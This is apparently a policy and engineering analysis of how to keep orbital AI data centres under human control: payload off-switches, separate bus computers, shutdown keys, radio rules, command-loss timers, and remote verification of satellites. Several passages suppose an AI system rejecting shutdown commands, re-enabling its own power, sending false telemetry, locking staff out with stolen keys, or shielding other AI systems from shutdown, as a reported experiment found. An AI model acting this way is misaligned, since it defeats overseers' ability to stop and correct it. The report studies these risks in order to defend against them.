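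Deorbiting a satellite requires power, steering and a working command link for weeks, so the operator has to lower its orbit first and passivate it (remove its stored energy) near the end of the descent. If the AI system on board is dangerous, the satellite's computing payload should have no power during the descent.

In most emergencies, the best choice would be to cut the payload's power and leave the bus running. That stops the AI system quickly, keeps the satellite under control, and lets the operator reverse a mistake. It would also give governments the milder option that Leicht thinks they would lack, if the operator is willing and able to send the command.

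### Why the bus needs its own computer

Cutting the power stops an unwilling AI system only if the system cannot turn the power back on. Satellite builders already have a good way to ensure this, because they usually run the bus on a separate computer that is slow but robust and does little else. If the payload cannot send commands to that computer, software on the payload cannot restore its own power, however capable it is.

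Completely isolating the payload from the bus is impractical, because the payload has to send its results through the satellite's laser terminals and may need to report its temperature or request more cooling. In Google's October test, the team asked the Gemma model to report on the state of the satellite's systems, so some readings from the bus presumably reached the payload. Reading such data does not by itself let a model change anything, but messages from the payload to the bus could be dangerous. Engineers can limit those messages to a short list of requests and program the bus to reject any that would override a command from the ground.

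Starmind's lasers would carry both the payload's traffic and the operator's commands. If one router handled both and an AI system took it over, the system could discard the order to stop. Authentication would not prevent this, because it only keeps the system from forging orders without the key. How well the backup radio protects against a misbehaving AI system depends on whether SpaceX wires its receiver directly to the satellite's bus, bypassing the router.

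Operators may nevertheless want AI systems to run the satellite bus. If one in a thousand satellites in a constellation of one million needed attention on a given day, staff would have 1,000 cases to handle. Ordinary software can deal with many of these, but a model already running on the satellite could diagnose unusual faults before an engineer could get to them.

An operator that gave the model that role would lose the main advantage of the separate computer. The model could reject a shutdown command, close a switch again, or turn the panels back towards the Sun. It could also send false telemetry showing no current on the payload's lines. This might be the most dangerous failure, because staff would believe the shutdown had worked and stop trying. High-priority commands that bypass the bus computer would offer some protection if the model could not reverse them.

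### Who can send the command

A satellite with perfect separation would still accept commands from an AI system that controlled the operator's keys, because authentication proves only that the sender has the key, not that a person made the decision. An AI agent with full access to the control centre could send valid commands, replace the keys and lock out the staff without any access to the satellite's own computers.

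The same agent might also protect other AI systems from shutdown, as Gemini 3 Flash did in the Berkeley and Santa Cruz experiment, so it should not be the only route for a stop order.

An operator could reduce this risk with a separate key that authorises only one command, which cuts power to the payload. People could keep the key on a device with no network connection and send the command through an antenna that the normal control software cannot reach. Someone who stole the key could cause an expensive outage but could not use it to steer the satellite or restart its computers.

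Requiring several people to approve the order makes misuse harder, but requiring too many could prevent a legitimate shutdown. Suppose five people each hold part of the key, and each is independently unreachable 10% of the time. If all five must take part, the attempt fails about 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). If any three are enough, it fails only about 0.9% of the time, and a thief would still need to compromise three people.

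The operator also has to decide how many satellites should share a key. With a single group key, one short message can stop the whole constellation, but anyone who steals the key can do the same. Separate keys limit the damage from a theft and add little traffic to the laser network, since 4,000 messages of 100 bytes total 400 kilobytes. Separate messages take much longer to send over the radio backup, so a group key that can only cut power might be worth the risk there.

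All these precautions protect against false orders, but they cannot stop an opponent from jamming the signal with radio noise. If the operator loses the keys, the satellite will reject its owner's commands too. Operators therefore keep spare copies of the keys in separate places, which is even more important if control of the satellite ever has to pass to somebody else.

### The legal duty to stop transmitting

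International law already requires satellites to have an off-switch, but only for their radios. The rule is No. 22.1 of the Radio Regulations, a treaty of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates radio frequencies. It requires satellites to carry devices that can immediately end their emissions on command from the ground, whenever the Regulations call for it. The purpose is to stop interference with other users.

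The American counterpart, section 25.207 of the FCC's rules, is looser. It requires satellites to be "capable of ceasing radio emissions by the use of appropriate devices". This wording appears in FindLaw's *Cessation of emissions* and in a version of CustomsMobile's *Cessation of emissions* checked in February 2026. The rule lists battery life, timing devices and ground command as examples, so a timer could apparently satisfy it without any command from Earth. The FCC is stricter with amateur satellites. Section 97.207, in eCFR's *Space station*, requires their operators to be able to silence them by command whenever the agency orders it.

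In July 2026 the FCC adopted new satellite rules, Part 100, to replace Part 25. According to the FCC's *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026), most of the operating rules carried over with little or no change. Section 25.207's requirement that satellites be able to stop transmitting has therefore probably survived, but that general statement does not confirm it. The Legal 500's *FCC's Spectrum Abundance Report And Order* (2026) reports that Part 100 had not taken effect by 3 November, so section 25.207 probably still applied when the FCC approved Starmind on 25 November. The treaty binds the United States in any case.

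The FCC also requires an applicant for a ground station to name a contact in the United States who is available at all hours and has the authority and ability to stop transmissions. This contact does not have to work where the operator controls the satellites. The FCC has tentatively concluded that every satellite it licenses should also have a control point in the United States, and has asked whether another company could provide it on the operator's behalf. The FCC wants operators to respond faster to hazards in space, but the proposal would also give officials who needed to stop an AI system at least one known place, within reach of American courts, from which someone could send the command.

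None of these rules requires an operator to be able to stop the computing. A Starmind satellite would normally communicate by laser with its radio transmitter off, so it could comply with an order to end radio emissions without changing anything. Its chips would keep running, and it would still send the results by laser.

The rules do not appear to cover the lasers either. The ITU defines radio waves as those below 3,000 GHz. A typical communications laser has a wavelength of 1,550 nanometres, and its frequency is the speed of light divided by the wavelength:

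f = c/λ = (3 × 10⁸ m/s) ÷ (1.55 × 10⁻⁶ m) ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁴ Hz

That is about 190,000 GHz, more than 60 times the limit.

Regulators have authority over the radio links between Starlink satellites and the ground, which Starmind's traffic must pass through. Shutting those links would cut off Starmind's users, but it would also cut off Starlink's millions of internet customers and the main route for sending commands to Starmind. SpaceX could instead block Starmind's ordinary traffic within Starlink and let commands through. That would be a much better way to contain a misbehaving AI system, but it depends on SpaceX cooperating and keeping control of Starlink's routers.

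The Starmind licence does not seem to fill the gap. None of the conditions New Atlas lists concern how the computers are operated. The dispute before the approval did not centre on computing either, since the main headings of SpaceX's March filing are about sharing orbits, radio interference, astronomy, the environment, and waivers of FCC rules.

One reason is that the FCC mainly regulates communications. SpaceX argued in the same filing that the agency has no jurisdiction over how bright satellites look from the ground, and the company could argue the same about what their computers do. But the FCC already imposes conditions on debris, which also has little to do with radio, so the limits of its jurisdiction are not as firm as SpaceX suggests.

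The Office of Space Commerce, part of the US Department of Commerce, could also set a standard. It has proposed a voluntary certification for space missions that existing rules do not clearly cover, and the FCC says it will include such certifications in its licences as far as it can. The office could ask operators to show that they can cut the payload's power by a route the payload cannot block, and to test it before the satellite climbs to its final orbit. However, a company that did not want such a switch could choose not to apply.

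## What happens if contact with Earth is lost?

A satellite that loses contact with Earth normally keeps running. Its builders program it to protect itself, keep its batteries charged and try to restore the link, because a short radio failure would otherwise end the mission. An orbital data centre built the same way could keep computing with nobody in charge if the link failed, the operator went out of business (situation D), or an AI system blocked the operator's commands (situation B). The data centre would lose capacity each year as parts failed, and only new satellites from Earth could make up the loss.

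### Why satellites have to act alone

A typical ground station can reach a satellite in low Earth orbit during perhaps four to six short passes a day, so without relays they are out of contact more than 95% of the time. Laser links between neighbouring satellites close most of that gap, but a satellite that has lost its orientation cannot aim its laser.

Some faults cannot be left for even a few minutes. If a coolant pump stops, the chips overheat within seconds. If the satellite turns away from the Sun while its computers are running at full load, a battery sized for one eclipse runs out in little more than half an hour.

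Large constellations also have to avoid collisions without waiting for staff. Starlink satellites detect close approaches and dodge them on their own, according to Mediasat's *SpaceX Gets Approval to Launch 1 Million Data Center Satellites* (2026). Forethought puts the total at more than 300,000 manoeuvres a year, or 35 to 40 per satellite. At that rate, a million Starmind satellites would make 35 to 40 million a year, more than one every second, and crowding would probably push the rate higher. Staff could not approve each manoeuvre, so the satellites would have to steer themselves, and this ability would also let them keep operating for a while without their operator.

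Satellites that lost contact with Earth could not keep avoiding collisions indefinitely, because the software that plans their manoeuvres needs forecasts of where other objects will be. Most of the data for those forecasts come from radars and telescopes on the ground, and a forecast is of little use after a few days. The satellites could still exchange their own positions by laser, but they would gradually lose track of debris and of other companies' satellites.

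According to Báo Mới's *Mỹ cấp phép SpaceX Starmind triển khai một triệu trung tâm*, the FCC considers it very unlikely that laser failures would force all one million Starmind satellites to use the backup radio at once. That assessment seems reasonable for accidental failures, since each satellite has its own lasers, but it is less reassuring about a software error or an attack that affects every satellite in the same way.

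### Safe mode and the command-loss timer

Fault protection is the onboard software that detects and handles faults. It constantly compares sensor readings with fixed limits. If the battery voltage stays too low for several readings in a row, for example, the software may first switch to a spare part. If that doesn't help, the software puts the satellite into safe mode, a minimal state in which the satellite stays powered and reachable.

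When the bus enters safe mode, it cuts power to everything it can do without and turns the solar panels towards the Sun. It then switches to a wide-beam antenna, which works even when the satellite is pointing the wrong way, and waits for instructions. The payload is usually one of the first things to lose power, so an AI system on board would stop until the bus left safe mode.

A satellite can go days without receiving a command and not trigger its automatic fault responses, because its battery is full, its chips are cool and its pointing is steady. Engineers therefore add a command-loss timer, an onboard countdown that restarts with every valid command. If it reaches zero, the software treats the lack of commands as a possible fault in the satellite's own radio. It switches to a spare receiver, tries other antennas, and often enters safe mode.

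NASA's Voyager 2 probe has a timer that switches it to its spare receiver if it goes too long without a command. In April 1978 its controllers sent no commands for a week, so the probe switched to the spare, which turned out to be faulty. Soon after the probe switched back, the main receiver failed for good. NASA has commanded Voyager 2 through the faulty spare ever since.

All these steps are meant to keep the spacecraft alive and restore contact. Engineers could program the same timer to cut the payload's power and keep it off, as a kind of dead man's switch. But an operator that earns money from every hour of computing has a reason not to, because a fault on the ground could then switch off thousands of healthy satellites.

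### Galaxy 15 and IMAGE

Galaxy 15, a television relay satellite belonging to the company Intelsat, stopped responding to controllers on 5 April 2010 at 09:48 UT, according to USGS's *Space Weather Events of April 5, 2010 and the Galaxy 15 satellite*. It was in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up, where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator.

Galaxy 15's relay payload kept working, so customers still had service and Intelsat did not at first consider the problem very serious, according to The Space Review. It soon sent a spare satellite, Galaxy 12, to take over. Galaxy 15 then drifted towards its neighbours with its payload still on. With its customers gone, nobody was deliberately sending it anything to rebroadcast, another article in The Space Review noted. But it could still pick up signals meant for a neighbouring satellite and repeat them, causing interference. Intelsat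 tried to force the payload off in May and failed, so it spent months working with other operators to protect their broadcasts as Galaxy 15 drifted past.

Galaxy 15 stopped because it ran out of power. It lost its fixed orientation towards Earth, so its panels no longer faced the Sun, and on 23 December its battery was empty. The command unit then reset, as designed, and began accepting commands again, according to an Intelsat statement in *Galaxy 15 Under Control Again* (Cowing, 2010). Intelsat put the satellite into safe mode 262 days after losing control of it.

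Intelsat blamed the firmware (the built-in software) of the satellite's command and telemetry equipment, according to NextTV's *Intelsat Regains Control Of Galaxy 15 'Zombie' Satellite*. USGS had earlier named solar storms as the probable cause. Both could be right, since a storm may have triggered the firmware fault. Either way, the payload stayed on because nothing on board was set to turn it off when commands were lost. A timer that restarted the command unit after a few days without a valid command might have ended the episode within a week.

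The other satellite, NASA's IMAGE, studied the charged particles trapped in the Earth's magnetic field. It stopped transmitting in December 2005, probably because a protective switch had cut the power to its radio, and NASA gave up the mission. In January 2018 Scott Tilley, an amateur searching for a secret American satellite, picked up a signal that turned out to come from IMAGE. NASA confirmed the find and received data showing that the main control system still worked. The radio probably came back on because a long passage through the Earth's shadow had drained the battery and reset the electronics. Nobody had been listening regularly, so IMAGE may have been transmitting for years.

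An empty battery probably caused the reset in both cases. A data centre in a dawn-dusk orbit gets almost constant sunlight and would rarely drain its battery by accident, so a fault like Galaxy 15's could last longer. But IMAGE could stay powered without active steering because it spun steadily and had solar cells all around its body. A satellite like AI1 has to keep large panels turned towards the Sun, so if its steering failed, its computers would probably stop within hours.

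### How long a cluster could keep computing

Suppose that a cluster loses contact but its steering and power supply keep working. Its computing capacity would still shrink, because nobody can replace a dead chip. If it loses a fixed share r of its remaining capacity each year, the capacity after t years is:

C(t) = C₀ × (1 − r)ᵗ

Forethought's cost model assumes that 9% of the remaining capacity is lost each year. At that rate, 62% is left after five years (0.91⁵) and 39% after ten (0.91¹⁰). Capacity falls to half after about 7.4 years (ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.91).

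| Yearly loss | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Time until half is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 13.5 years |
| 9% | 62% | 39% | 7.4 years |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 3.1 years |

The 9% annual failure rate is an assumption for estimating costs, and nobody has measured it in orbit. Forethought based it on a cluster of 16,384 H100 GPUs that Meta ran on the ground, where it reports 419 hardware failures in 54 days. Counting all of them would give about 17% a year, so the lower figure probably covers only the GPUs and their memory. Many such failures clear after a restart, which would make the true loss smaller, but radiation and repeated heating and cooling could make it larger.

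The AI system could also keep running long after half its GPUs had failed. A Rubin rack starts with 72 GPUs, and if 9% of the remaining GPUs failed each year, it would still have about 28 after ten years. Each GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory, so eight could hold a one-terabyte model with enough memory left to run it. The rack would take about 23 years to fall to eight GPUs. In practice, a pump, a power converter or the bus would probably fail long before then and disable the whole rack. But a one-gigawatt constellation has 4,000 racks, and it would still have 40 after losing 99% of them.

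Power would probably last as long as the chips. Forethought assumes cheap silicon solar cells that lose 8% of their output a year, so it adds about 52% more panels at the start to still deliver full power after five years. At that rate, the panels would deliver about 66% of full power after ten years, when only 39% of the chips would still work. Batteries matter more for the Starmind satellites in tilted orbits, where they would charge and discharge about 16 times a day, or nearly 30,000 times in five years.

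Steering is a more likely weak point. Forethought attributes about 20% of spacecraft failures to the system that controls which way the satellite points. The spinning wheels that do most of the pointing often last 15 years, but the thrusters on Starlink satellites are rated for only five. Without thrusters or propellant, a satellite can't dodge debris or counteract drag.

Drag is the friction of the thin air that remains at orbital heights. It lowers a circular orbit at a rate of:

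da/dt = −ρ × (C_d A/m) × √(μa)

Here a is the satellite's distance from the Earth's centre, ρ the density of the air, C_d a drag coefficient of about 2.2, A the area facing forward, m the satellite's mass, and μ a constant for the Earth's gravity (3.99 × 10¹⁴ m³/s²). The density falls steeply with height, so drag is much weaker a few hundred kilometres higher.

The satellite's forward-facing area depends on whether it is still under control. In a dawn-dusk orbit the Sun is off to one side, so panels that face it cut through the air edge-on. A tumbling satellite presents, on average, half its panel area. At SpaceX's figure of 70 kW per ton, a 250 kW satellite would weigh about 3.6 tonnes. It would need some 1,300 m² of panels if they performed like those Forethought describes for the next Starlink model. The times below assume average air density, no working thrusters, and a forward-facing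 area of 36 m² under control or 650 m² when tumbling.

| Starting altitude | Time to fall, panels edge-on | Time to fall, tumbling |
|---|---|---|
| 500 km | About 2 years | About 7 weeks |
| 600 km | About 12 years | About 8 months |
| 1,000 km | About 1,200 years | About 70 years |

These estimates are rough because an active Sun heats and expands the upper atmosphere, and the density at 500 or 600 km can vary tenfold over the solar cycle. In February 2022 a moderate solar storm brought down 38 of 49 newly launched Starlink satellites, which were then only 210 km up. Still, the table shows that a dead, tumbling satellite falls fairly quickly, but unfortunately one that still points at the Sun and computes can stay up many times longer.

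A sinking satellite would also lose its constant sunlight. Once it had dropped from 600 to 500 km, its orbital plane would turn about 5% too fast to stay aligned with the Sun, drifting by some 18 degrees a year. After several years, the satellite would pass through Earth's shadow on every orbit.

Higher orbits avoid most of the drag but expose the chips to more radiation, which slowly damages them. Forethought estimates that chips at 550 km, behind 10 mm of aluminium, would receive about 150 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation) a year. Google tested one of its Trillium TPUs and saw the first memory irregularities at 2,000 rad, which would take about 13 years to build up at that rate, and no permanent failures up to 15,000 rad.

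At 800 km the dose is 1,000 to 2,000 rad a year, so the irregularities could begin within one or two years. The dose rises roughly tenfold for every additional 300 km. At 1,000 km a chip would therefore reach 15,000 rad, the highest dose in Google's test, in about two to three years, and nobody knows how much more it could tolerate. Engineers can add shielding, which is cheap compared with the chips. SpaceX would probably need it for its higher satellites, because the main orbital bands in its filing run from 550 km to 1,002 km, according to Báo Mới.

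Radiation also flips individual bits in memory, but this would do little to stop a cluster that has lost contact with Earth. Error-correcting memory repairs nearly all the flips, and the computers can reload the model's weights from their drives.

These figures suggest that an abandoned cluster at around 600 km could do useful work for most of a decade, and that a few satellites could last longer. The designers aim for about five years, which is how long they expect the hardware to be worth running, but nothing would force it to stop then.

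### What the cluster would need from Earth

An operator has to keep launching satellites to maintain its capacity. If satellites last five years, a one-gigawatt constellation of 4,000 needs 800 replacements a year. At 30 to 50 satellites per flight, that takes 16 to 27 Starship launches. SpaceX is currently allowed 25 Starship launches a year from Starbase, its site in South Texas, and has asked for 456 (Wall, 2026, *SpaceX wants to launch Starship more than 450 times per year*). Forethought puts the limit for all Starship sites at 145. A government could therefore cap the size of the fleet by refusing to permit more launches.

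A launch ban could not stop the fleet quickly. If the fleet lost 9% of its computing capacity a year, 91% would still be running after 12 months. If a fifth of the satellites reached the end of their lives each year and shut down on schedule, 80% would remain. A ban therefore makes sense as a threat to a company with long-term plans, but it is nearly useless against an AI system that could do serious harm within days.

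Over several years, these percentages understate the threat. Forethought expects new chips to deliver five to ten times the performance per watt every few years. If performance per watt rose fivefold over five years, a cut-off cluster with 62% of its chips left would do only about 12% of the work of a new cluster that used as much power as the old one did originally. A company racing its competitors could hardly accept falling that far behind.

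Launch capacity was already scarce in the autumn of 2026, even without any government trying to restrict it. New Glenn, the Blue Origin rocket that Google has booked for Suncatcher, has not flown since one exploded in May and wrecked the company's only launch site. Blue Origin had promised to resume flights by the end of the year, but gave up that target in November. The next launch is provisionally due no earlier than 22 January 2027, according to TecnoAndroid's *New Glenn, ritorno al volo non prima del 22 gennaio 2027*.

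On 15 November a Vulcan rocket failed about ten minutes after lift-off, destroying 40 Amazon internet satellites. Mediasat's *Amazon Loses 40 Amazon Leo Satellites in Vulcan Centaur Rocket Failure* (2026) reports that the rocket's builder, United Launch Alliance, had never lost a whole mission in 20 years. The investigation will probably ground Vulcan for months. This leaves Amazon short of launches rather than satellites, as it had built its 1,000th satellite in October but had fewer than 400 in orbit before the failure.

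Amazon's response also shows that the problem can take years to solve, even with money. On 3 December it ordered 120 more New Glenn launches, but they don't start until 2029 (Neenan, 2026, *Amazon Locks in 120 More Launches with Blue Origin*).

SpaceX is phasing out Falcon 9, although the rocket still works well. It made more than half of the nearly 330 launches to low Earth orbit in 2025, according to UA.News' *SpaceX turns away Falcon 9 customers to focus on Starship*, which relays a Fortune report. In November, for the first time in four years, SpaceX launched no Starlink satellites on Falcon 9, a deliberate step in its move to Starship, according to iXBT's *Falcon 9 уходит, а Starship пока не набрала обороты* (2026). Starship had delivered satellites on only two flights, in September and November, with 26 on each.

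The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American launches, can already ground a rocket. In May it required SpaceX to investigate a mishap before Starship could fly again, according to Spaceflight Now's *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches* (2026). That was a routine safety measure, but it shows that SpaceX complies with the agency's orders.

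However, using this power against SpaceX in a dispute would put the government's own launches at risk. Dreier (2026), in *Starship's triumph and Vulcan's failure*, notes that SpaceX has carried seven out of ten NASA launches since 2020 and that the government has no immediate alternative to Falcon 9. The rocket flew six US national security missions in November alone. Officials could ground only Starship, or only launches of data-centre satellites, but SpaceX could respond by giving government missions a lower priority. Google, Starcloud and other companies that buy their launches could not retaliate in this way. The scarcity of rockets therefore gives the government the most influence over the companies that are furthest behind.

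The influence also belongs mainly to states with launch sites. Leicht suggests that countries such as Norway, New Zealand and Australia could build their own, because they have open sea to the north or south for launches into sun-synchronous orbit. He thinks some companies might welcome escaping the US government. New sites would spread control among more countries, but they would also let a company grounded by one government seek permission to launch from another.

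Chips and solar panels are further points of control. Forethought thinks that by the time Starship flies often, chip production may limit orbital computing more than launches do. A government that controls exports of advanced chips could therefore delay a constellation before launch. Leicht adds that China dominates the supply of solar panels, so an American operator might depend on a rival state for power. Like a launch ban, these measures affect only satellites that have not yet launched.

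Paying customers also have some influence over an operator, but less after launch. An operator has to recover $35 billion or more per gigawatt over five years, so if its customers left, it would soon stop ordering satellites and might go bankrupt. Bankruptcy alone would not stop the satellites already in orbit, though, because they cost almost nothing to run.

### How much control ground stations give

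Closing ground stations immediately cuts an orbital data centre off from its users and from any computers it might attack, which a launch ban does not do. Leicht doubts that ground stations give governments "lasting leverage" in an extreme crisis, partly because the operator could move to a backup site. He also thinks the AI agents on the satellites would come to little harm in the meantime.

The small amount of data that language models need supports his view. An ordinary Starlink terminal, which a person can carry, can download at around 100 megabits per second, or 12.5 million bytes. At about four bytes per token (a word or part of a word), that is roughly 3 million tokens a second, enough for 30,000 AI agents that each write 100 tokens a second. The same terminal could download a one-terabyte model in about 22 hours:

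8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁸ bits/s = 80,000 s

Closing the large ground stations would ruin a data centre's ordinary business, but a determined group could still communicate with the system through one small dish.

This works only if the operator of Starlink or another satellite network agrees to carry the traffic. If SpaceX defied the government, officials would have to find and close stations and terminals in many countries, so Leicht's doubts seem justified in that case. A smaller company that rented its connection from SpaceX would be much easier to cut off, because SpaceX could block it.

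Leicht's argument is weaker when the AI system has escaped the company's control and the company wants to stop it. Someone still has to set up the backup station, connect it to the internet and keep it secret. The AI system could pay people to do that or break into existing stations, but both take time and could attract attention, and the company and the authorities would be looking for traffic through such stations. Closing the known stations could therefore contain most of the harm for days or weeks.

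Regulators also have some influence over where companies build new ground stations. According to Báo Mới, SpaceX must get a licence for a ground station before its Starmind satellites can connect to it directly by radio. A company that wanted to keep its licences therefore could not move to a new site in the United States without regulators knowing. The rule would not stop a company that had decided to break the law, or prevent the use of a station abroad.

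The larger drawback is that by closing every station, officials would also block the operator's own commands. The satellites' command-loss timers would start to run down, and the onboard software would spend the following days trying to restore the link. Keeping a few stations open under guard, and letting them transmit only commands, would be safer because the operator could then switch the computers off.

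## Can outsiders check what an orbital data centre is doing?

If an operator says it has switched off its satellites, or promises to run only certain models on them, outsiders may want proof. They can send an inspector to a data centre on the ground, but for one in orbit they have to rely on inspections before launch, observations from telescopes and other spacecraft, and signed messages from the chips. These methods can show how much hardware is in orbit and probably whether it is in heavy use, but they reveal much less about what it computes.

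### What an inspector finds on the ground

An inspector inside a data centre can count the racks and read the chips' serial numbers. The cabling shows whether the chips can work together on a large training run, which needs very fast links between thousands of them. Power meters show how heavily the chips have been used. If 10,000 chips each draw 1 kW including cooling, running them all for a 30-day month takes 7.2 million kWh (10,000 kW × 720 h), so an operator whose meters show that total cannot claim that half the chips sat idle. Logs list users and programs, and the inspector can question staff separately to check whether their accounts match the logs.

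Every major framework for governing AI assumes that somebody can audit it. A space lawyer argues in an article on Mondaq, a legal commentary website, that this assumption fails in orbit. An auditor there can't reach the hardware, observe its operation in real time or verify that data has been deleted, and so depends on remote analysis and the operator's word. The lawyer says better contracts would not help, and calls for standards for remote attestation, certification before launch, and incident reporting rules that suit satellites. The lawyer also warns against paperwork that only looks like compliance, arguing that a company doesn't have a control unless it can show how a regulator or court would verify it remotely.

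Outsiders could inspect part of an orbital data centre's operation on Earth, because the operator's staff, control centre and many of its logs stay there. An inspector could sit in the control room and watch the telemetry arrive. But she could not check it against the machines in orbit, which matters if the operator is lying or an AI system has falsified the readings. If the satellite belongs to another state, she probably won't get into the control room either.

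### Inspection before launch

The factory and the launch site are the last places where inspectors can open a satellite. SpaceX plans to build its AI satellites at one plant in Bastrop, Texas, which would make inspection easier. Inspectors could record the chips' serial numbers, copy the built-in software, test the off-switch, and trace the wiring to confirm that the payload cannot restore its own power. They would then have to seal the satellite or guard it until lift-off.

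Some inspection results would stay valid for longer for a satellite than for a data centre on the ground, where an operator can add racks after the inspector leaves. A satellite's chip count cannot rise unless another spacecraft brings new parts.

Inspectors would not have to open every satellite. If a share p of them differs from the approved design, the chance that a random sample of n includes at least one is:

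1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose an operator has altered 40 of the 4,000 satellites in a one-gigawatt constellation, or 1%. A random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one altered satellite (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If the operator had altered only one, the same sample would miss it more than nine times out of ten. Sampling is therefore likely to expose large-scale cheating but unlikely to find a single sabotaged machine.

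Software is harder to check because it can change after launch, so an inspector's copy could be out of date within days. *A Wardenclyffe in Space*, an essay from the US think tank the Foundation for American Innovation, predicts that operators will move more of a chip's behaviour into firmware, because they can update firmware remotely but can't replace the chip.

The essay also describes the risk of tampered optical transceivers, which a visual inspection would miss. These modules turn a chip's electrical signals into light and run their own firmware, and a tampered one can fake its identity or cut a link. In 2025 all the transceivers in Google's TPU clusters came from China, and two Chinese companies made about 70% of Nvidia's. The think tank expects SpaceX to avoid Chinese suppliers because the company does classified government work.

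The US government could carry out such checks when the FAA reviews a rocket's payload, which it already does before licensing a launch. That review covers public safety and national security, and officials would need new rules, and probably new expertise, to examine AI computers. They would have no such access to a satellite launched from China.

### Tracking and photographing satellites

Anyone can look up the orbits of most satellites in a public catalogue, which uses data from the US Space Surveillance Network, a worldwide set of radars and telescopes. *Thermal infrared characterization of spatially unresolved resident space objects* (Catsamas, Caddy and colleagues, 2025) reviews how well such instruments work. Ground telescopes need clear weather and a sunlit target, and many can observe only at night. Radar works in any weather, but a satellite twice as far away returns one-sixteenth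 of the signal. Few radars can detect satellites far beyond 2,000 km, but nearly all the planned data centres would fly below that.

Tracking shows how many satellites there are, where they fly and when they manoeuvre, but not what they are for. About 22% of the objects in orbit have no known classification.

Photographs reveal more. Several companies now use satellites to photograph other satellites as they fly past, which the industry calls non-Earth imaging. The smallest detail that a perfect telescope can make out is about:

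s = 1.22 λd/D

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, d the distance and D the width of the telescope's mirror or lens. With a 40 cm telescope and blue light (0.4 micrometres), the smallest visible detail from 100 km away is about 12 cm. An analyst could use such an image to measure the solar panels and radiator of a 70 m satellite quite accurately. For a satellite in geostationary orbit, some 35,000 km from the camera, the smallest visible detail is about 40 m, so the satellite would appear as little more than a dot.

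Outsiders can already buy pictures of satellites without the owners' agreement. HEO, an Australian-owned imaging company, expected to have access to more than 60 sensors in low Earth orbit by the end of 2025. Its American arm has a contract with the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, and HEO's *Building the Information Layer for Space* describes similar work for Britain's National Space Operations Centre. HEO's list of press coverage includes a story about the first public look at one of SpaceX's "Mini" Starlink satellites in orbit.

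Satellites in the higher Starmind orbits would be harder to photograph. Catsamas and colleagues write that commercial constellations can take detailed pictures of satellites up to about 750 km in good conditions, while Starmind's licence covers orbits up to 1,002 km. HEO has since launched the first camera with a US licence to image satellites above 800 km, and more are flying on other companies' spacecraft. Oxford (2026), in *LizzieSat 3 hosts HEO USA non Earth imaging payload in orbit*, reports that one of them sent back images confirming it was working.

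Outsiders would learn little by intercepting the data centre's laser links. A 1,550 nm laser beam from a 10 cm telescope spreads to only about 40 m across after 1,000 km, so an eavesdropper would have to fly almost directly in its path. Even then, encryption would hide the content. SpaceX could measure the traffic because it would pass through Starlink, but outsiders would again depend on the operator for those measurements.

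### Sending a spacecraft to look

A spacecraft that matches another's orbit can study it for days instead of photographing it in passing. The US military has done this near geostationary orbit since 2014 with its GSSAP satellites. In early 2020 the head of the US Space Force said two Russian satellites were following an American spy satellite and had come within about 160 km of it.

Commercial companies can get much closer. In 2024 ADRAS-J, a spacecraft built by the Japanese company Astroscale, flew around an abandoned Japanese rocket stage in low Earth orbit and approached to about 15 m. The stage could not help ADRAS-J navigate, and a silent data centre might not help an inspecting spacecraft either.

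Reaching the target is easy only if the two orbits are already similar. To tilt its orbit by an angle θ, a spacecraft moving at speed v has to change its velocity by:

Δv = 2v sin(θ/2)

A satellite travelling at 7.5 km/s must change its velocity by 1.3 km/s to tilt its orbit by 10 degrees, which is more than many satellites can manage in their whole lives. An inspection spacecraft would therefore have to stay with one ring of satellites, though it could visit a great many within that ring. In the sample layout from SpaceX's filing, neighbouring satellites at an altitude of 725 km are about 4 km apart. A spacecraft orbiting 1 km lower would move ahead of them by about 9.4 km per orbit (3π × 1 km), or 137 km a day. It would pass about 34 satellites a day and all 11,131 in the ring in about eleven months, using almost no fuel.

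Close inspection by another spacecraft works only if the operator tolerates it. Starmind satellites could dodge the inspecting spacecraft automatically, as Starlink satellites do. The spacecraft would also be a collision hazard in such a crowded ring, so the operator would have a legitimate reason to object.

An inspection spacecraft can see damage, which way the panels point, and any antennas that were not in the approved design from close up. With a thermal camera, it could also measure the radiator's temperature. It cannot see which chips are inside a shielded rack or what they are doing. To open the rack, it would have to capture the satellite, and no treaty gives outsiders a right to do that in orbit. The Outer Space Treaty does provide for visits to installations on the Moon.

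### Why a satellite cannot hide its power use

A satellite like AI1 gets all its power from the solar panels, and their area limits how much it can use:

P = ηSA

Here η is the share of sunlight that the cells turn into electricity, S is the strength of sunlight near the Earth (about 1,360 W/m²) and A is the panel area. Suppose photographs show 1,300 m² of panels. Cheap silicon panels might convert 14% of the light and the best space cells about 30%, so the satellite can produce between roughly 250 and 530 kW. A battery can supply more than that for a while but has to recharge from the same panels. Only a nuclear reactor could sustain more power than the panels supply, and it would produce a lot of heat of its own.

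Nearly all the electricity then leaves the satellite as heat, because the laser beams that carry data away take only a tiny fraction of it. An observer can therefore use the radiator as a rough power meter, by solving the Stefan-Boltzmann law for temperature:

T = (P/εσA)^(1/4)

Here A is the area of both radiator faces. With the same emissivity of 0.9, and still ignoring sunlight and heat from the Earth, a 110 m² radiator shedding 250 kW reaches the 113 °C (386 K) found earlier, which is too hot for ordinary chips. The Free Press Journal's *How Will SpaceX's AI Data Centres Work In Space?* lists 160 m² of radiators and an average load of 175 kW for AI1. Those figures give much more plausible temperatures.

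| Heat to shed | 110 m² radiator | 160 m² radiator |
|---|---|---|
| 250 kW | 386 K (113 °C) | 352 K (79 °C) |
| 175 kW | 353 K (80 °C) | 322 K (49 °C) |
| 50 kW | 258 K (−15 °C) | 235 K (−38 °C) |

To work out how much power a data centre is using from its radiator's temperature, an observer also needs a photograph good enough to measure the radiator's area. At about 80 °C, a 110 m² radiator sheds 175 kW and a 160 m² radiator sheds 250 kW. Heat output also depends on the fourth power of absolute temperature, so a 1% error in that temperature makes the power estimate wrong by about 4%.

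AI1's radiator would stand out from those on other satellites. The International Space Station sheds about 70 kW through 422 m² of radiators, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX details its AI1 compute satellite*. AI1 at full power would shed 9 to 14 times as much per square metre, depending on which radiator figure is right.

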